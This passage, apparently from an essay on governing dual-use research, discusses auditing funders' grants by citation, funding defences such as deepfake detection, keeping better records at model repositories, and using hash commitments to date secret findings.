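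Auditing past grants requires no prediction. Hutchins and colleagues found that research funded by the U.S. National Institutes of Health makes up 10% of the published literature but about 30% of the substantive research that clinical studies cite, according to University Research Park's *Machine learning analysis of research citations highlights importance of federal funding*. Per paper, that is 3.9 times the rate for all other research. A funder of AI research could calculate the same ratio for military, surveillance and safety uses.

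The audit should compare the grants with similar research from other funders, since a health agency's grants would be expected to lead to more clinical work than the average funder's. Funders that keep records of the applications they narrowly rejected could also use the method of Azoulay and colleagues to estimate how many uses their money added.

Paying for defences makes sense when the evidence is too weak to justify stopping anything. If a certain kind of image generator seems to attract deepfake makers, a funder can support better detection without blocking the generators. Sandberg expects this approach to meet less political resistance than cutting a field's funding, although it works only if the chosen defence reduces the risk.

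Better records would let these measurements inform more decisions. Model repositories could ask uploaders to state each model's purpose as well as the model it was built from, and could keep dated records of the models they remove. Patent offices could publish yearly counts of security reviews by reason, without identifying any application. When a conference accepts a paper, it could ask the authors and reviewers to forecast the paper's uses, then score the forecasts five years later. The scores would give people who screen research a measured catch rate and false-alarm rate, which they now lack.

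A laboratory doing secret research could add a long random string to its findings and publish a hash of the result on the day it makes them. The string would stop anyone from testing guesses against the hash, so the hash would reveal nothing about the content. Once the findings were safe to release, the laboratory could publish them with the string, and anyone could recompute the hash to confirm that the laboratory had the findings by that date.
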